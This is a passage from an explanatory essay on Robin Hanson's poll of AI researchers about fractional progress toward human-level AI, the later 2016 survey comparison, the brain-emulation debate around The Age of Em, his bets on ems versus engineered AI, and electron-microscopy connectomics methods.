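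His other rule was that people should judge a field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. Hanson wanted to prevent people from defining a subfield in hindsight around the problems that computers happened to solve. But the rule excludes any line of research that began less than twenty years ago, even if it turned out to matter most for general AI.

### The answers

*Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page that the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts updated as the poll grew, lists the answers by person and subfield. The table below combines that list with the details in Hanson's post.

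| Year | Person | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer given |
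| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level 20 years earlier | No answer given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Several | No single figure | No answer given |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
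| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years only |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | No answer given |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years only |
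| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer given |

Most of the numerical answers are 10% or less, and 5% is the most common. An exception is constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet many conditions at once, as when a school draws up a timetable with no clashes. Computers were better at it than people before the twenty years began, so there was no remaining distance to human ability to measure.

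Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, agreed with both Cardie and Faltings. He said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while answering deeper questions still had far to go. When searching for a fact or page relevant to a query, computers had far surpassed people at finding everything relevant and were fairly good at leaving out the rest. His answer does not reduce to a percentage, since a single figure would have to average over tasks at very different stages within one subfield.

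Everyone who answered in 2012 said progress in their subfields had not noticeably accelerated. From 2014 on, four people reported acceleration and two reported a slowdown. Kelley, Kautz and Legault all said the acceleration had come in the few years before they spoke, so it began between about 2011 and 2013, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was starting to spread through the field. None of the people on the list answered for neural networks or for machine learning as a whole.

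### From a share to a date

Hanson's extrapolation assumes that a subfield will keep covering ground at the same average speed. If it covered a share *f* of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, and the time still to go is

20/*f* − 20 years.

An answer of 5% means 400 years in total, of which 380 remain. An answer of 10% leaves 180 years, and Cardie's 20% for language leaves 80. Any answer under 1% leaves more than 1,980 years.

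Small differences in the estimated share change the forecast a lot when the share is low. A researcher who said 4% instead of 5% would add a century to the forecast, and one who said 6% would take 67 years off it. People probably can't judge a research field's progress to the nearest percentage point, so even on its own assumptions the method gives only a rough range.

The assumption of constant speed has a much larger effect. Suppose instead that the rate of progress doubles every twenty years. A subfield that covered 5% in the last twenty years would cover 10% in the next twenty, then 20%, then 40%. Sixty years from now it would have covered 75% of the distance, and it would finish about eight years after that. The wait falls from 380 years to 68. With a smooth doubling every twenty years, the general formula for the time still to go is

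20 × log₂(1 + 1/*f*) − 20 years.

The table gives the results for this case and for a rate that doubles every ten years.

| Share covered in the last 20 years | Years to go at a constant rate | If the rate doubles every 20 years | If the rate doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 113 | 62 |
| 5% | 380 | 68 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 | 30 |
| 20% | 80 | 32 | 20 |

If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the wait is shorter and the initial estimate matters much less. Forecasts based on estimates of 1% and 20% then differ by a factor of about three, compared with 25 at a constant rate.

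When Hanson asked about acceleration, several people said they had seen none. But the slower kind of doubling would be very hard to notice. A subfield that covered 5% in twenty years while its rate doubled would have covered about 2.1% in the first decade and 2.9% in the second. A researcher who cannot tell 4% from 6% would not see that difference and could honestly report steady progress. "No noticeable acceleration" is therefore compatible with both 380 years and 68 years.

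A slowdown has an equally strong effect in the other direction. If the rate halved every twenty years, a subfield that had covered 5% would approach 10% but never pass it. Two of the nine people who gave a view on pace thought their fields were slowing, so Hanson's assumption of a constant rate was at least a compromise between the views he heard, though most of his result depends on it.

### Why ask about the past instead of the future

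When other people asked researchers for the date of human-level AI, the answers were far earlier. Researchers typically expected it in thirty or forty years, but by Hanson's count most subfields had covered only 5–10% of the distance in the previous twenty, with little sign of acceleration. As Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, these estimates conflict unless something changes.

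Hanson put more trust in the answers about past progress, and gave his reasons in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. One is that people contradict themselves when they predict dates. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a large survey, supports him on this. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 40 years. Other respondents first considered several particular jobs and then said when machines would be able to do every job. Their median answer was 90 years. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first.

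He explained the contradiction with construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think differently about near, concrete things than about distant, abstract ones. In the abstract, people rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, so they become overconfident. They may be sure of having a happy marriage one day but unsure whether their present relationship will last the week. Researchers asked "When will we have human-level AI?" tend to think abstractly, but when asked about problems they have worked on for twenty years, they recall everything that they and their colleagues tried and failed to do. Grace describes a similar contrast between the "inside view", in which people imagine how their own project will go and tend to finish late, and the "outside view", in which they extrapolate from how similar efforts went.

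These are good reasons to distrust the dates, but they don't show that the shares are accurate. Someone absorbed in a field's unsolved problems may take the solved ones for granted and underrate the field's progress. The contradiction between 40 and 90 years shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which.

Hanson also believed that no single discovery was likely to upset the trend. He said that in every academic field the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small part of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved mostly by small steps over the nineteenth century and after. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but thought computer science had seen jumps of that size before. The locomotives are better evidence than the citations, because citations measure how academics give credit, which may have little to do with how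 much an idea improves a machine.

He added that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay much the same: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." In 2019 he thought this condition still held, because he saw the AI boom then under way as similar to earlier ones.

### The same question in a larger survey

The 2016 survey was a better test of the method. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The replies were confidential, whereas Hanson published most of those he received with the respondents' names.

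Each participant received a random selection of the questions. One set followed Hanson's approach and asked people which research area they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and what share of the distance it had covered in that time, using the points *A*, *B* and *C*. Participants did not need twenty years of experience. A person with six years in a field estimated its progress over those six years.

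In 2020, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compared the two groups of answers. To estimate the years remaining, AI Impacts divided each person's years in the field by the share of the way to human level covered in that time, as Hanson had, and subtracted the years already past. It used 107 of the 111 answers from the 2016 survey, leaving out those who said their subfield had already reached human level.

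| Group | Number of people | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all answers used | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a 5% answer in 2012, which implied that 380 years remained. Eight of those had passed by 2020. The larger survey reduced the forecast to about a tenth of that figure.

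It also removed the conflict that had puzzled Grace. A median of 36 years from 2020 means 2056, and the direct question about dates gave a median of 40 years from 2016, which is also 2056. The exact match must be partly luck, because a different wording of the direct question gave later dates. But the match suggests that asking about past progress doesn't by itself produce forecasts of several centuries, and Hanson's result depended heavily on whom he asked.

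When AI Impacts sent Hanson its comparison, he pointed out that he had limited his sample to people with twenty years in their field. Experience did make a large difference among the 2016 respondents, and the eight with at least twenty years gave a median of 142 years. Eight people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the medians rise steadily with experience, so the pattern is probably real. The 142-year median is still well short of 372. Part of the remaining difference may be chance, and part may come from the choice of fields, since the 2016 survey covered only machine-learning researchers, not people in areas such as analogical reasoning or knowledge representation.

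### Why experienced researchers gave longer forecasts

AI Impacts offered two explanations. One is that most of the progress was recent, so a researcher who joined a field in 1996 averages slow early years with fast later ones, while one who joined in 2011 has seen only the fast years. The other is that newcomers overrate what their field has achieved in their time.

The answers about pace support the first explanation. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 10% said the first half. In Hanson's poll, 44% reported acceleration, but that was only four people out of nine. The median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for just six years, and so was comparing two periods of about three years each. People may well also remember last year's results more vividly than those of five years ago.

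Another possibility is that people name a similar percentage whatever the length of the period. Someone with twenty years in a field who says it has come 12% of the way implies a wait of about 143 years from 2020, while someone with four years who gives the same answer implies a wait of about 25. These figures are very close to the medians for the most and least experienced groups. The match could be a coincidence, because careers within each group varied in length, but the gap between the groups might reflect how people choose percentages more than the history of AI.

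How the gap should affect forecasts depends on whether the recent pace will last. If progress has accelerated and keeps accelerating, even the 24-year figure may be too long. Hanson thought the field was in a temporary boom, in which case the older researchers' long averages are the better guide, because they include quiet years as well as busy ones.

Senior researchers reported slower past progress than their juniors but expected human-level AI at about the same time. Grace and colleagues found no clear relation between how long ago respondents began a doctorate and when they expected machines to outperform people at everything. Perhaps the senior researchers expected progress to speed up, or their forecasts had little to do with what they had seen in their own fields.

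### A distance with no units

Neither survey defined a percentage point of progress. In Hanson's table, Faltings and Kautz put constraint satisfaction beyond human level, while Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said her field had covered 10% of the distance and was slowing down. They may have had different tasks in mind, such as solving a timetable or working out what the constraints are from a head teacher's vague complaints. On language, Cardie said 20% in 2013 and Kautz said 10% in 2016, although Kautz thought progress had recently sped up. In a straight-line forecast, Kautz's figure puts human-level ability a hundred years later than Cardie's does.

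People may also use different scales for different questions. Grace suggested that a researcher might expect the share of the distance covered to grow exponentially but not call steady exponential growth "acceleration". Such a person would answer "5%, no acceleration" and reasonably expect human-level AI within decades.

Cheaper computing is one reason to expect growth of that kind. The organisers of the 2016 survey told respondents that hardware had become 20 times cheaper over ten years, and asked how much AI would have progressed if it had become only five times cheaper. The median answer was 50% less. If constant progress depends on hardware improving at that pace, then 380 more years of it would require computing to become about 10⁴⁹ times cheaper. No known technology could come close to that, and the human brain achieves human-level intelligence on about 20 watts. So if progress has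 depended on hardware, the straight line must be wrong somewhere. Progress could slow when hardware stops improving, or the last stretch could need far less computing than the line implies. We can't tell from Hanson's numbers which is more likely.

### Which subfield sets the date

To get from forecasts for subfields to a forecast for general AI, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It noted that this assumption could fail if a few subfields were enough to produce a system that people would call general, or if general AI needed subfields that do not yet exist.

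Hanson's result depends heavily on this choice. If language alone were sufficient, Cardie's answer would put human-level AI 80 years away. If every subfield were necessary, the date would depend on the slowest one, and Husfeldt's answer for understandable explanation would put it more than 3,980 years away. Hanson thought a broadly capable AI would probably need human-level ability in most subfields, and his 2016 book used the poll to support a forecast that this would take several centuries. That forecast is plausible if each subfield has to solve its own problems separately, but much less so if one technique can improve many subfields at once.

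In 2016, answers for machine learning as a whole implied a median wait of 32 years, while answers for narrower areas implied 44. If the whole field reaches human level only when its parts do, it should take at least as long as a typical part, so the mismatch is a reason for some caution about adding up subfields. Hanson's theory of abstract thinking would explain the difference, since the broader question gives people less reason to think about particular obstacles. The theory also counts against one answer in his own poll, the 5% that Boden gave for no particular subfield.

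The poll's small size makes these problems worse. Hanson met the respondents at conferences, workshops and talks, including one of his own. Grace suggested he might have happened to reach slow subfields or people who are hard to impress. She also wondered whether he "somehow inspires modesty or agreement in his audience", since the answers matched the opinion he already held. About fifteen conversations are too few to rule this out. They are still some evidence that, in the mid-2010s, veteran researchers in several unrelated parts of AI did not think their fields were close to human ability.

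### What the poll left out

Hanson did not ask the same question of people who slice and image brains, trace neurons or build component models, so his answers can't be used to compare engineered AI with emulation. The closest was from Timothy Meese, who studies early vision in humans, the first stages of the brain's processing of what the eyes take in. His estimate of 5% with a noticeable slowdown was about "his field", by which he probably meant the scientific understanding of human vision. If so, his answer is about neuroscience and should not count towards a forecast for AI.

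Meese's answer, if it is evidence at all, is evidence against emulation. By Hanson's arithmetic, Meese's field is 380 years from its goal, and emulators would need some of what it studies to test their models. A supporter could fairly reply that Meese was describing functional understanding, most of which emulation is supposed to do without. But in that case the poll doesn't measure the speed of the work emulation does require.

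Progress in brain scanning looks very different depending on the scale used to measure it. The largest pieces of brain that neuroscientists had mapped by 2025 had a thousand times the volume of the cube Merkle set as a target in 1989. A whole human brain has about 1.25 million times the volume of one of those pieces, so on a linear scale they had come less than 0.0001 per cent of the way in 36 years. At that rate, the first complete map of a human brain would be about 45 million years away.

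Supporters of emulation would reject this forecast, because mapped volumes tend to grow exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, a thousandfold increase is about a third of the way from Merkle's cube to a whole brain, and the same arithmetic gives roughly 73 more years. But supporters who measure progress in scanning on a logarithmic scale need a reason to measure progress in AI on a linear one.

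## 2016 to 2021: The Age of Em, the deep learning boom and two bets

Hanson's poll supplied half of the comparison behind his book *The Age of Em* (2016). The book describes an economy in which software copies of human minds, or "ems", do most jobs, and it assumes that ems arrive before engineered AI. Hanson expected people to be able to make ems cheaply "within perhaps a century". He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that at past rates of progress engineered AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. This range fits the most common answers in the poll, 5% and 10%.

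Hanson did not think his estimate of a century for emulation was central to the argument. His forecasts hold even if ems take many centuries, as long as engineered AI, and any other upheaval of that size, takes longer. Delays in brain scanning alone therefore don't undermine the argument, but it does depend on how fast emulation progresses relative to engineered AI, and Hanson had collected data only on engineered AI. He based the estimate for emulation on his own judgement of when the scans, cell models and computers would be good enough.

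In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor was least sure of the assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand because it requires complex systems.

### Whether engineered AI would follow within hours

Some readers accepted that ems might come first but expected engineered AI "a few hours later", which would make the age of em too short to be worth studying. Hanson answered by measuring time in doublings of the world economy. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of AI progress at the current pace correspond to twenty doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. An em economy might double every month, so engineered AI would then be ten months away. But Hanson expected ems to run fast enough to fit a career into each doubling, so a typical em would experience at least ten centuries in those ten months.

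This calculation assumes that AI research speeds up only as much as everything else. Critics pictured a million copies of the best AI researchers, each a hundred times as productive as the average and running at a million times human speed. The world then had about a thousand average researchers, so research effort would rise a hundred-billion-fold, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

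Hanson replied that where people have measured it, research progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. He added that most useful innovation happens outside formal research, and that a million ems at that speed would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed. The square root alone doesn't help him much, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, which still shrinks three centuries to about eight hours. His point about cost is stronger, because an em economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could afford such a project.

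### Why signals should be separate from everything else

The Oxford roadmap assumed scale separation, and Hanson had a reason to expect it. He explained it in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, an older blog post that he quoted again when he defended the book. A signal processor is a system designed to maintain an intended relation between particular inputs and outputs. A telephone, for example, has to transmit a voice without letting the temperature of the room or the exact position of each atom in the wire change the sound much. Any good signal processor must therefore isolate the few variables that carry its signals from the many that don't. Evolution shaped brains to process signals, so Hanson expected brains to have this isolation too.

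We can state the claim more exactly by dividing the physical state of a brain cell into two groups of variables. Let *s* stand for the variables that carry signals, *z* for all the others, and *I* for the cell's inputs. In general the next signal state could depend on everything:

*s*(*t*+1) = *h*(*s*(*t*), *I*(*t*), *z*(*t*)).

Hanson claimed that *z* hardly affects the result as long as it stays within its normal range, so a modeller could ignore *z* and look for a much simpler rule that uses only *s* and *I*. He was confident that *s* is tiny compared with *z*, but admitted that nobody knew how many variables *s* contains.

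He pointed out that brains still work nearly as well after a knock on the head. People on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can still do most of what most jobs require. An em that worked like a mildly drugged person would be good enough for his economic forecasts.

Hanson was answering the writer Tim Lee, who had argued that one computer can emulate another only because its designers specified which details matter, and that nature comes with no such specification. Lee expected small errors in models of neurons to grow until they ruined the whole simulation, as small errors ruin long-range weather forecasts. Hanson replied that weather is not a signal processor, so nothing has pushed it to isolate its large movements from its small ones.

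Lee then said that Hanson had changed his position. Hanson had earlier suggested that engineers could port a brain without understanding it, but now he wanted them to identify its key signals, which takes some understanding. Hanson answered that they need a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell, but not an account of how the whole brain works. He said good models already existed for some types. This answer is consistent with the porting analogy, but it leaves the remaining work in the component models, where there was the least evidence. Separating *s* from *z* for a synapse requires experiments to find which of its chemical changes affect later signals, including signals a year later.

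### Jones's objection and Hanson's reply

The physicist Richard Jones thought that brains have no layer of logical operations separate from their physics. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, an essay on his blog Soft Machines, he compared a brain with a mobile phone's processor. No two processors have the same arrangement of atoms, and nobody could simulate one atom by atom. Engineers can still predict a processor's output almost perfectly, because its circuit elements have sharp thresholds and behave the same way despite small differences in their materials. Its logical operations form a separate layer above the physics. Jones stressed that this layer exists because people designed it, and he saw no reason to expect one in an organ that evolved.

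He also gave biological reasons. When a brain learns, the information passing through its synapses rebuilds them, so software and hardware keep changing each other. The values in the equations for a synapse differ from one synapse to the next and change over time. Without understanding the molecules, researchers would have to measure these values one synapse at a time, which they cannot do in a living brain. Hayworth hoped to read a synapse's strength from its size in an electron microscope image, but strength is only one of the values a model might need.

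Jones concluded that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. Some proteins can act as logic gates because they speed up a reaction only when particular other chemicals are attached to them. Single-celled organisms use networks of such proteins to find food and avoid poisons, and neurons inherited the same machinery. An accurate simulation would therefore have to follow molecules, which would take more computing power than any advance foreseeable at the time could provide. Jones still expected somebody to map the wiring of a human brain, perhaps within decades. He was sure that nobody then alive would be uploaded, but much less sure that uploading was impossible in principle.

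Jones later reviewed *The Age of Em*, and Hanson answered him in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. Hanson said that evolution does design things and, like human designers, benefits from modularity, which is why bodies have separate organs. He also argued that rewiring during operation is no obstacle, because engineers already make programmable chips whose connections can change. He added that randomness is easy to imitate and that most supporters of emulation already expected scans to record a lot of chemistry. His main objection was that Jones's argument would apply equally to muscles, lungs and blood, which also consist of molecules. Yet engineers have built working replacements for many organs without simulating their molecules.

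The programmable chip is a poor example, because its designers gave it a clean digital layer before anyone rewired it. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested a better test, Adrian Thompson's experiment using artificial evolution to design circuits on such a chip. The evolved circuit had no digital layer and depended on stray electrical effects that a human designer would have tried to suppress. So selection can produce a working signal processor that doesn't isolate its signals. Brains probably face more pressure to be robust than Thompson's circuit did, since the same genes have to build a brain that works in many different bodies and through fevers and injuries. That makes some isolation likely, but it doesn't show at what level of detail to look for it.

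Jones thinks many molecular states belong among the variables in *s*. Hanson's argument can't rule this out. It implies that evolution isolates whatever is irrelevant to the signals, but if a neuron stores a memory in the state of its proteins, those proteins are relevant. The example of the other organs doesn't rule it out either, because a muscle mainly pulls and doesn't store a lifetime of memories.

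The two men also had different standards of success. Jones wanted a copy that would predict a particular person's future behaviour and convince an outsider that it had captured that person's identity, while Hanson needed only a worker that could do a job. A copy that lost some molecular detail might therefore fail Jones's standard but still meet Hanson's.

### What artificial ears show

Hanson's favourite evidence was the cochlear implant. He wrote that 200,000 people with artificial ears proved his point daily. An article on the website of Stanford University's neuroscience institute later put the number at well over 300,000. The device turns sound into electrical signals, which an electrode in the inner ear uses to stimulate the auditory nerve. Nobody had to simulate the ear's molecules to build it, so at this one place in the nervous system, a signal that leaves out almost all of the biology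 is good enough to be useful.

The implant is weaker evidence for copying without understanding. Its designers knew what an ear does and built a different device to do part of it, much as aircraft designers did with flight, rather than scanning an ear and reproducing its cells. In his reply to Jones, Hanson himself credited artificial organs to "models of the function" of the originals. Another reader of his blog wrote that "how much you can discard depends on how much you understand."

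Implants also rely on the user's living brain, which gradually learns to understand the crude version of speech they provide. Michael Merzenich, a neuroscientist who helped develop them, compared that version to "playing Chopin with your fist". An emulation would have no healthy brain to correct its mistakes. It might learn to compensate for some of them if its learning rules were accurate, but those rules are among the hardest parts to get right.

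A harder and more relevant test would be to replace a piece of tissue that stores memories. Engineers would have to build the replacement from a scan and general cell models, then check whether the animal still remembered what it had learned. Success would be much better evidence for Hanson's view than artificial ears are, because the replacement would have to preserve details that nobody had understood in advance.

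### Why moving a mind might be cheaper than building one

Hanson also made an argument that doesn't depend on how neurons work. When he announced a bet on which kind of AI would dominate, he argued that complex adapted systems, such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, are very expensive to create from scratch. Each has built up a huge number of small adjustments to its surroundings, and the more it has, the more sense it makes to modify the system or move it somewhere new. A biologist who wants a microbe to produce insulin edits an existing bacterium rather than inventing a new organism.

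Human minds are among the most intricately adapted systems we know, and the world economy has adapted to them. Hanson therefore expected any new kind of mind that inherited most of this detail to have an advantage. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, a post about two Twitter polls from August 2017, he added that human-like software already fits language, firms, law and government. Only a quarter of respondents expected it to lose badly to familiar kinds of software once both ran on the same hardware. More expected wholly new kinds of software to beat both.

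This gives supporters a reason to expect engineered AI to take a long time to develop even if no insight is missing. Somebody would have to supply a program with thousands of ordinary skills and bits of knowledge. But the argument is stronger on how much effort copying would save than on whether copying is feasible. Moving an old system saves effort only if there is a way to move it. A comment on Overcoming Bias stated the condition well. Copying is worthwhile if most of the useful detail lies in how a very large number of parts are arranged, and the parts themselves are of relatively few types. A scan could then record the arrangement, and researchers would need to study only the types. Jones's objection amounts to doubting that the types are few or simple enough.

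The argument also treats copying a brain and designing every detail by hand as the main options. A program that learned from text and recordings made by people could inherit much of human adaptation without a brain scan. It would miss whatever the record leaves out, as with the diary in the earlier example, but many employers might not need the rest. One of Hanson's readers made a similar point about ems, suggesting that most jobs would go to software that captured only part of a human mind. For example, a helpline worker needs to recognise a caller's anger but doesn't need to take offence at it.

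In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson noted that old technologies often stay in wide use long after better ones appear. Cities are ten thousand years old, yet only about half of all people live in them. This is a reason to think ems could keep some jobs alongside engineered AI, but it has little bearing on which would arrive first.

### Deep learning as another boom

By 2016 deep learning had produced enough striking results that many people expected AI to transform the economy soon. Hanson disagreed in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*. He compared deep learning to a new way of making pipes that is worth its cost only for the very largest ones. It would allow spectacular demonstrations, but the total benefit would be modest because most of the value of pipes is in small ones. He thought deep learning gave better predictions where firms had a great deal of data and skilled staff, but most firms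 had small problems that simpler statistics could handle. A computer scientist had told him that most firms asking for advanced AI really needed to clean up their data and then use linear regression, which fits a straight line to it.

He was disputing a 2013 estimate by Frey and Osborne that computers might take over 47% of US jobs, perhaps in a decade or two. He reasoned that if a change that large had begun, the prediction industry should already be growing enormously and its projects succeeding at an astonishing rate. But he had heard that most attempts to use the new methods produced less value than the old ones would have. Self-driving vehicles were a plausible exception. Even if they displaced most drivers within a few decades, though, he thought that would be within the historical range of job automation, and that ten more jobs of that size would have to be automated in the same period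 to exceed it.

This was a reasonable report on how businesses used deep learning in 2016, though Hanson relied on what practitioners told him. It was much weaker as a twenty-year forecast. New methods often begin as expensive tools for a few large problems, and in his pipe analogy Hanson simply assumed that deep learning would stay that way. If one costly program could serve millions of small uses, the large pipe would in effect supply all the small ones. He also judged deep learning as a tool for business predictions, which is a narrow basis for judging how close it could bring AI to human abilities.

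In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that people had been excited about AI in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1990s, each time pointing to impressive demonstrations. In the 1960s, some thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything. Experienced researchers knew better, he said, because they could list the simplifications that had made each success possible, as they could for AlphaGo.

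### Many small steps or one discovery

In the interview Hanson put most weight on what he called lumpiness, meaning how much progress comes in a few large jumps. Suppose AI will take two centuries on average. If it depends on a single jump that could come at any time, the chance that it comes next year is about one in 200, which he agreed would be high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on a great many small improvements, it will take about two centuries, give or take perhaps 10%, and next year is practically ruled out.

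He thought the second picture was right, since even a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, and he expected the same of intelligence. He believed minds are smart because they contain many tools, each good for a limited range of tasks, and he saw little reason to think there was a simple secret left to find. He suggested that people who believe in such a secret tend to picture someone like the mathematician John von Neumann when they think of intelligence, and to suppose that von Neumann had a handful of special advantages over everyone else.

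This is the slow-progress premise. In a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a research funder, Hanson had distinguished three ways human-level AI might arrive: brain emulation, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, and a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. The breakthrough premise would have undermined his extrapolation, because the speed of past improvements is little help in predicting when somebody will make an unexpected discovery.

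The choice matters a good deal with his figures. If emulation arrived in exactly a century, and the discovery that would produce engineered AI had a one in 200 chance of happening each year, engineered AI would still come first about 39% of the time. Emulation would be more likely to come first, but not by enough to justify planning around an age of em.

Hanson also used human evolution as evidence. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, so he thought a few modest improvements, in copying what others do and in controlling speech, had let people pass a threshold and start to accumulate culture. This counts against the idea that human intelligence required a radically new design. But it is also an example of small changes having an enormous effect once they crossed a threshold. If AI has similar thresholds, a long record of small steps would not guarantee that the final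 stage would be slow.

He said he might change his mind if he saw large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates. He also suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of progress.

### The bets with Fox and Barnett

Hanson made the bet mentioned above with Joshua Fox. They probably agreed on it no later than August 2016, because Hanson dated a clarification 16 August, and Fox referred to the bet in a comment on the economics site Econlib (2017) in July 2017. The bet is at even odds, and its terms are fairly precise:

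- **When it resolves.** The two men will look at the first time when non-biological general intelligence of human level or above routinely controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do. They count human brains as computing power.
- **Who wins.** Hanson wins if emulations of human brains, or AI closely derived from them, control more of the machines' share at that time. Fox wins if other kinds of AI do.
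- **What the loser pays.** The loser owes whatever $3,000, invested at the time of the bet in funds that track large American companies, has become worth.
- **When it is void.** The bet lapses if its terms no longer make much sense, for instance if nobody can say which systems are general or who controls what.

The clarification places hybrids on a scale from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular brain to general algorithms of the sort AI journals published at the time. The winner is the bettor whose end of the scale is closer to the actual outcome. A neuromorphic AI that borrowed a few principles from the brain would probably count for Fox.

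The bet concerns which kind of AI dominates first, so a single working em or a single human-level program would not settle it. It has no deadline. If funds returned 7% a year, the stake would be worth about $88,000 after fifty years, though either man might not live to collect it. Settling the bet would also require an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, and such estimates vary widely. Because the two men bet at even odds, we can infer only that Hanson thought his chance of winning was at least about half and Fox thought Hanson's chance was at most about half. Hanson invited others to state the odds they would accept because he wanted to find out what odds a market would set.

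The other bet is with Matthew Barnett, and Hanson wins it if ems come before engineered AI. Barnett posted it on the forecasting website Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, so the two had made the bet by autumn 2024. The question lists the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, among its topics, which suggests that this stake also depends on the stock market.

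In the autumn of 2024, the combined forecast of 71 people gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning his bet. Someone who agreed with them would want odds of about 32 to 1 before taking his side. The figure summarizes the forecasters' opinions and is not an independent measurement of progress in either field. They may wait decades to learn whether they were right, so they have less reason to be careful than they would with a question about next year.

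Metaculus also listed Hanson's bet that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Forecasters gave him a 1% chance of winning. This bet is a more direct test of his 2016 view that deep learning would be worth its cost only on rare, large problems.

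## 2008 to 2026: how far microscopy and segmentation have scaled

Hanson's bets may take decades to settle, but we can already check one part of the case for emulation against the record: supporters' claim that obtaining a brain's wiring is a matter of scale. When the Oxford roadmap appeared in 2008, the only complete map of an adult nervous system was the roundworm's, with about 300 neurons. By 2025 researchers had finished one for a male fruit fly, with 166,000. Part of this gain came from better microscopes, and much of the rest came from neuron-tracing software that relies on deep learning.

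### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Technicians first pump preservative chemicals through the animal's blood vessels as they kill it. They remove the brain and stain it with a heavy metal, usually osmium, which binds to the fatty membranes around cells and makes them stand out under an electron microscope. Then they set the tissue in resin so that a knife can cut it into thin slices.

*Automated Synapse Detection Method for Cerebellar Connectomics* describes a small example, a slice of mouse cerebellum that researchers stained with osmium and soaked in epoxy resin. A knife inside the microscope shaved about 50 nanometres off the block, the microscope photographed the new surface in six overlapping tiles, and the machine repeated this 1,000 times. Software then joined the tiles and aligned the layers. The resulting 3D image covered 175 × 122 × 50 microns, about the volume of the cube that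 Merkle set as a target in 1989.

The team separated the neurons with a U-Net, a neural network that marks the cell membranes in an image so that other software can treat each enclosed region as one cell. The network learned from eight small pieces of the block that people had traced by hand.

Errors can enter at every step. Stain may soak unevenly into a large piece of tissue, leaving some membranes too faint to see. A lost or torn section leaves a gap in every neuron that crosses it. *The mind of a mouse*, a proposal to map a whole mouse brain, lists staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and cutting it without losses among the remaining hurdles.

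Poor alignment is a dominant cause of tracing errors, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The best methods have reduced true misalignments to 0.06% of neighbouring image pairs. But a millimetre-long axon (a neuron's output fibre) can cross 50,000 images, so it would still pass through about 30 misaligned pairs. Many of these would be harmless, but the thinnest axons are so narrow that a small shift can line one up with its neighbour.

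Segmentation makes two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, leaving fragments whose synapses can't be assigned to a known cell. A merge error joins two neurons, so each appears to have the other's connections. Proofreaders look for both by inspecting the 3D shapes and scrolling through the images.

### How a flood-filling network traces a neuron

A program that marks membranes first and then groups voxels into cells can mistakenly merge two cells if the membrane between them is faint for a few voxels. Google researchers developed a different approach, the flood-filling network, which traces one neuron at a time.

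The program starts from a seed, a voxel that probably lies inside a neuron, and places a small 3D window around it. The network receives the image inside the window and a record of which voxels the program has already assigned to this neuron. It then calculates the probability that each voxel in the window belongs to the neuron. If that probability is high near an edge of the window, the program moves the window toward that edge and runs the network again.

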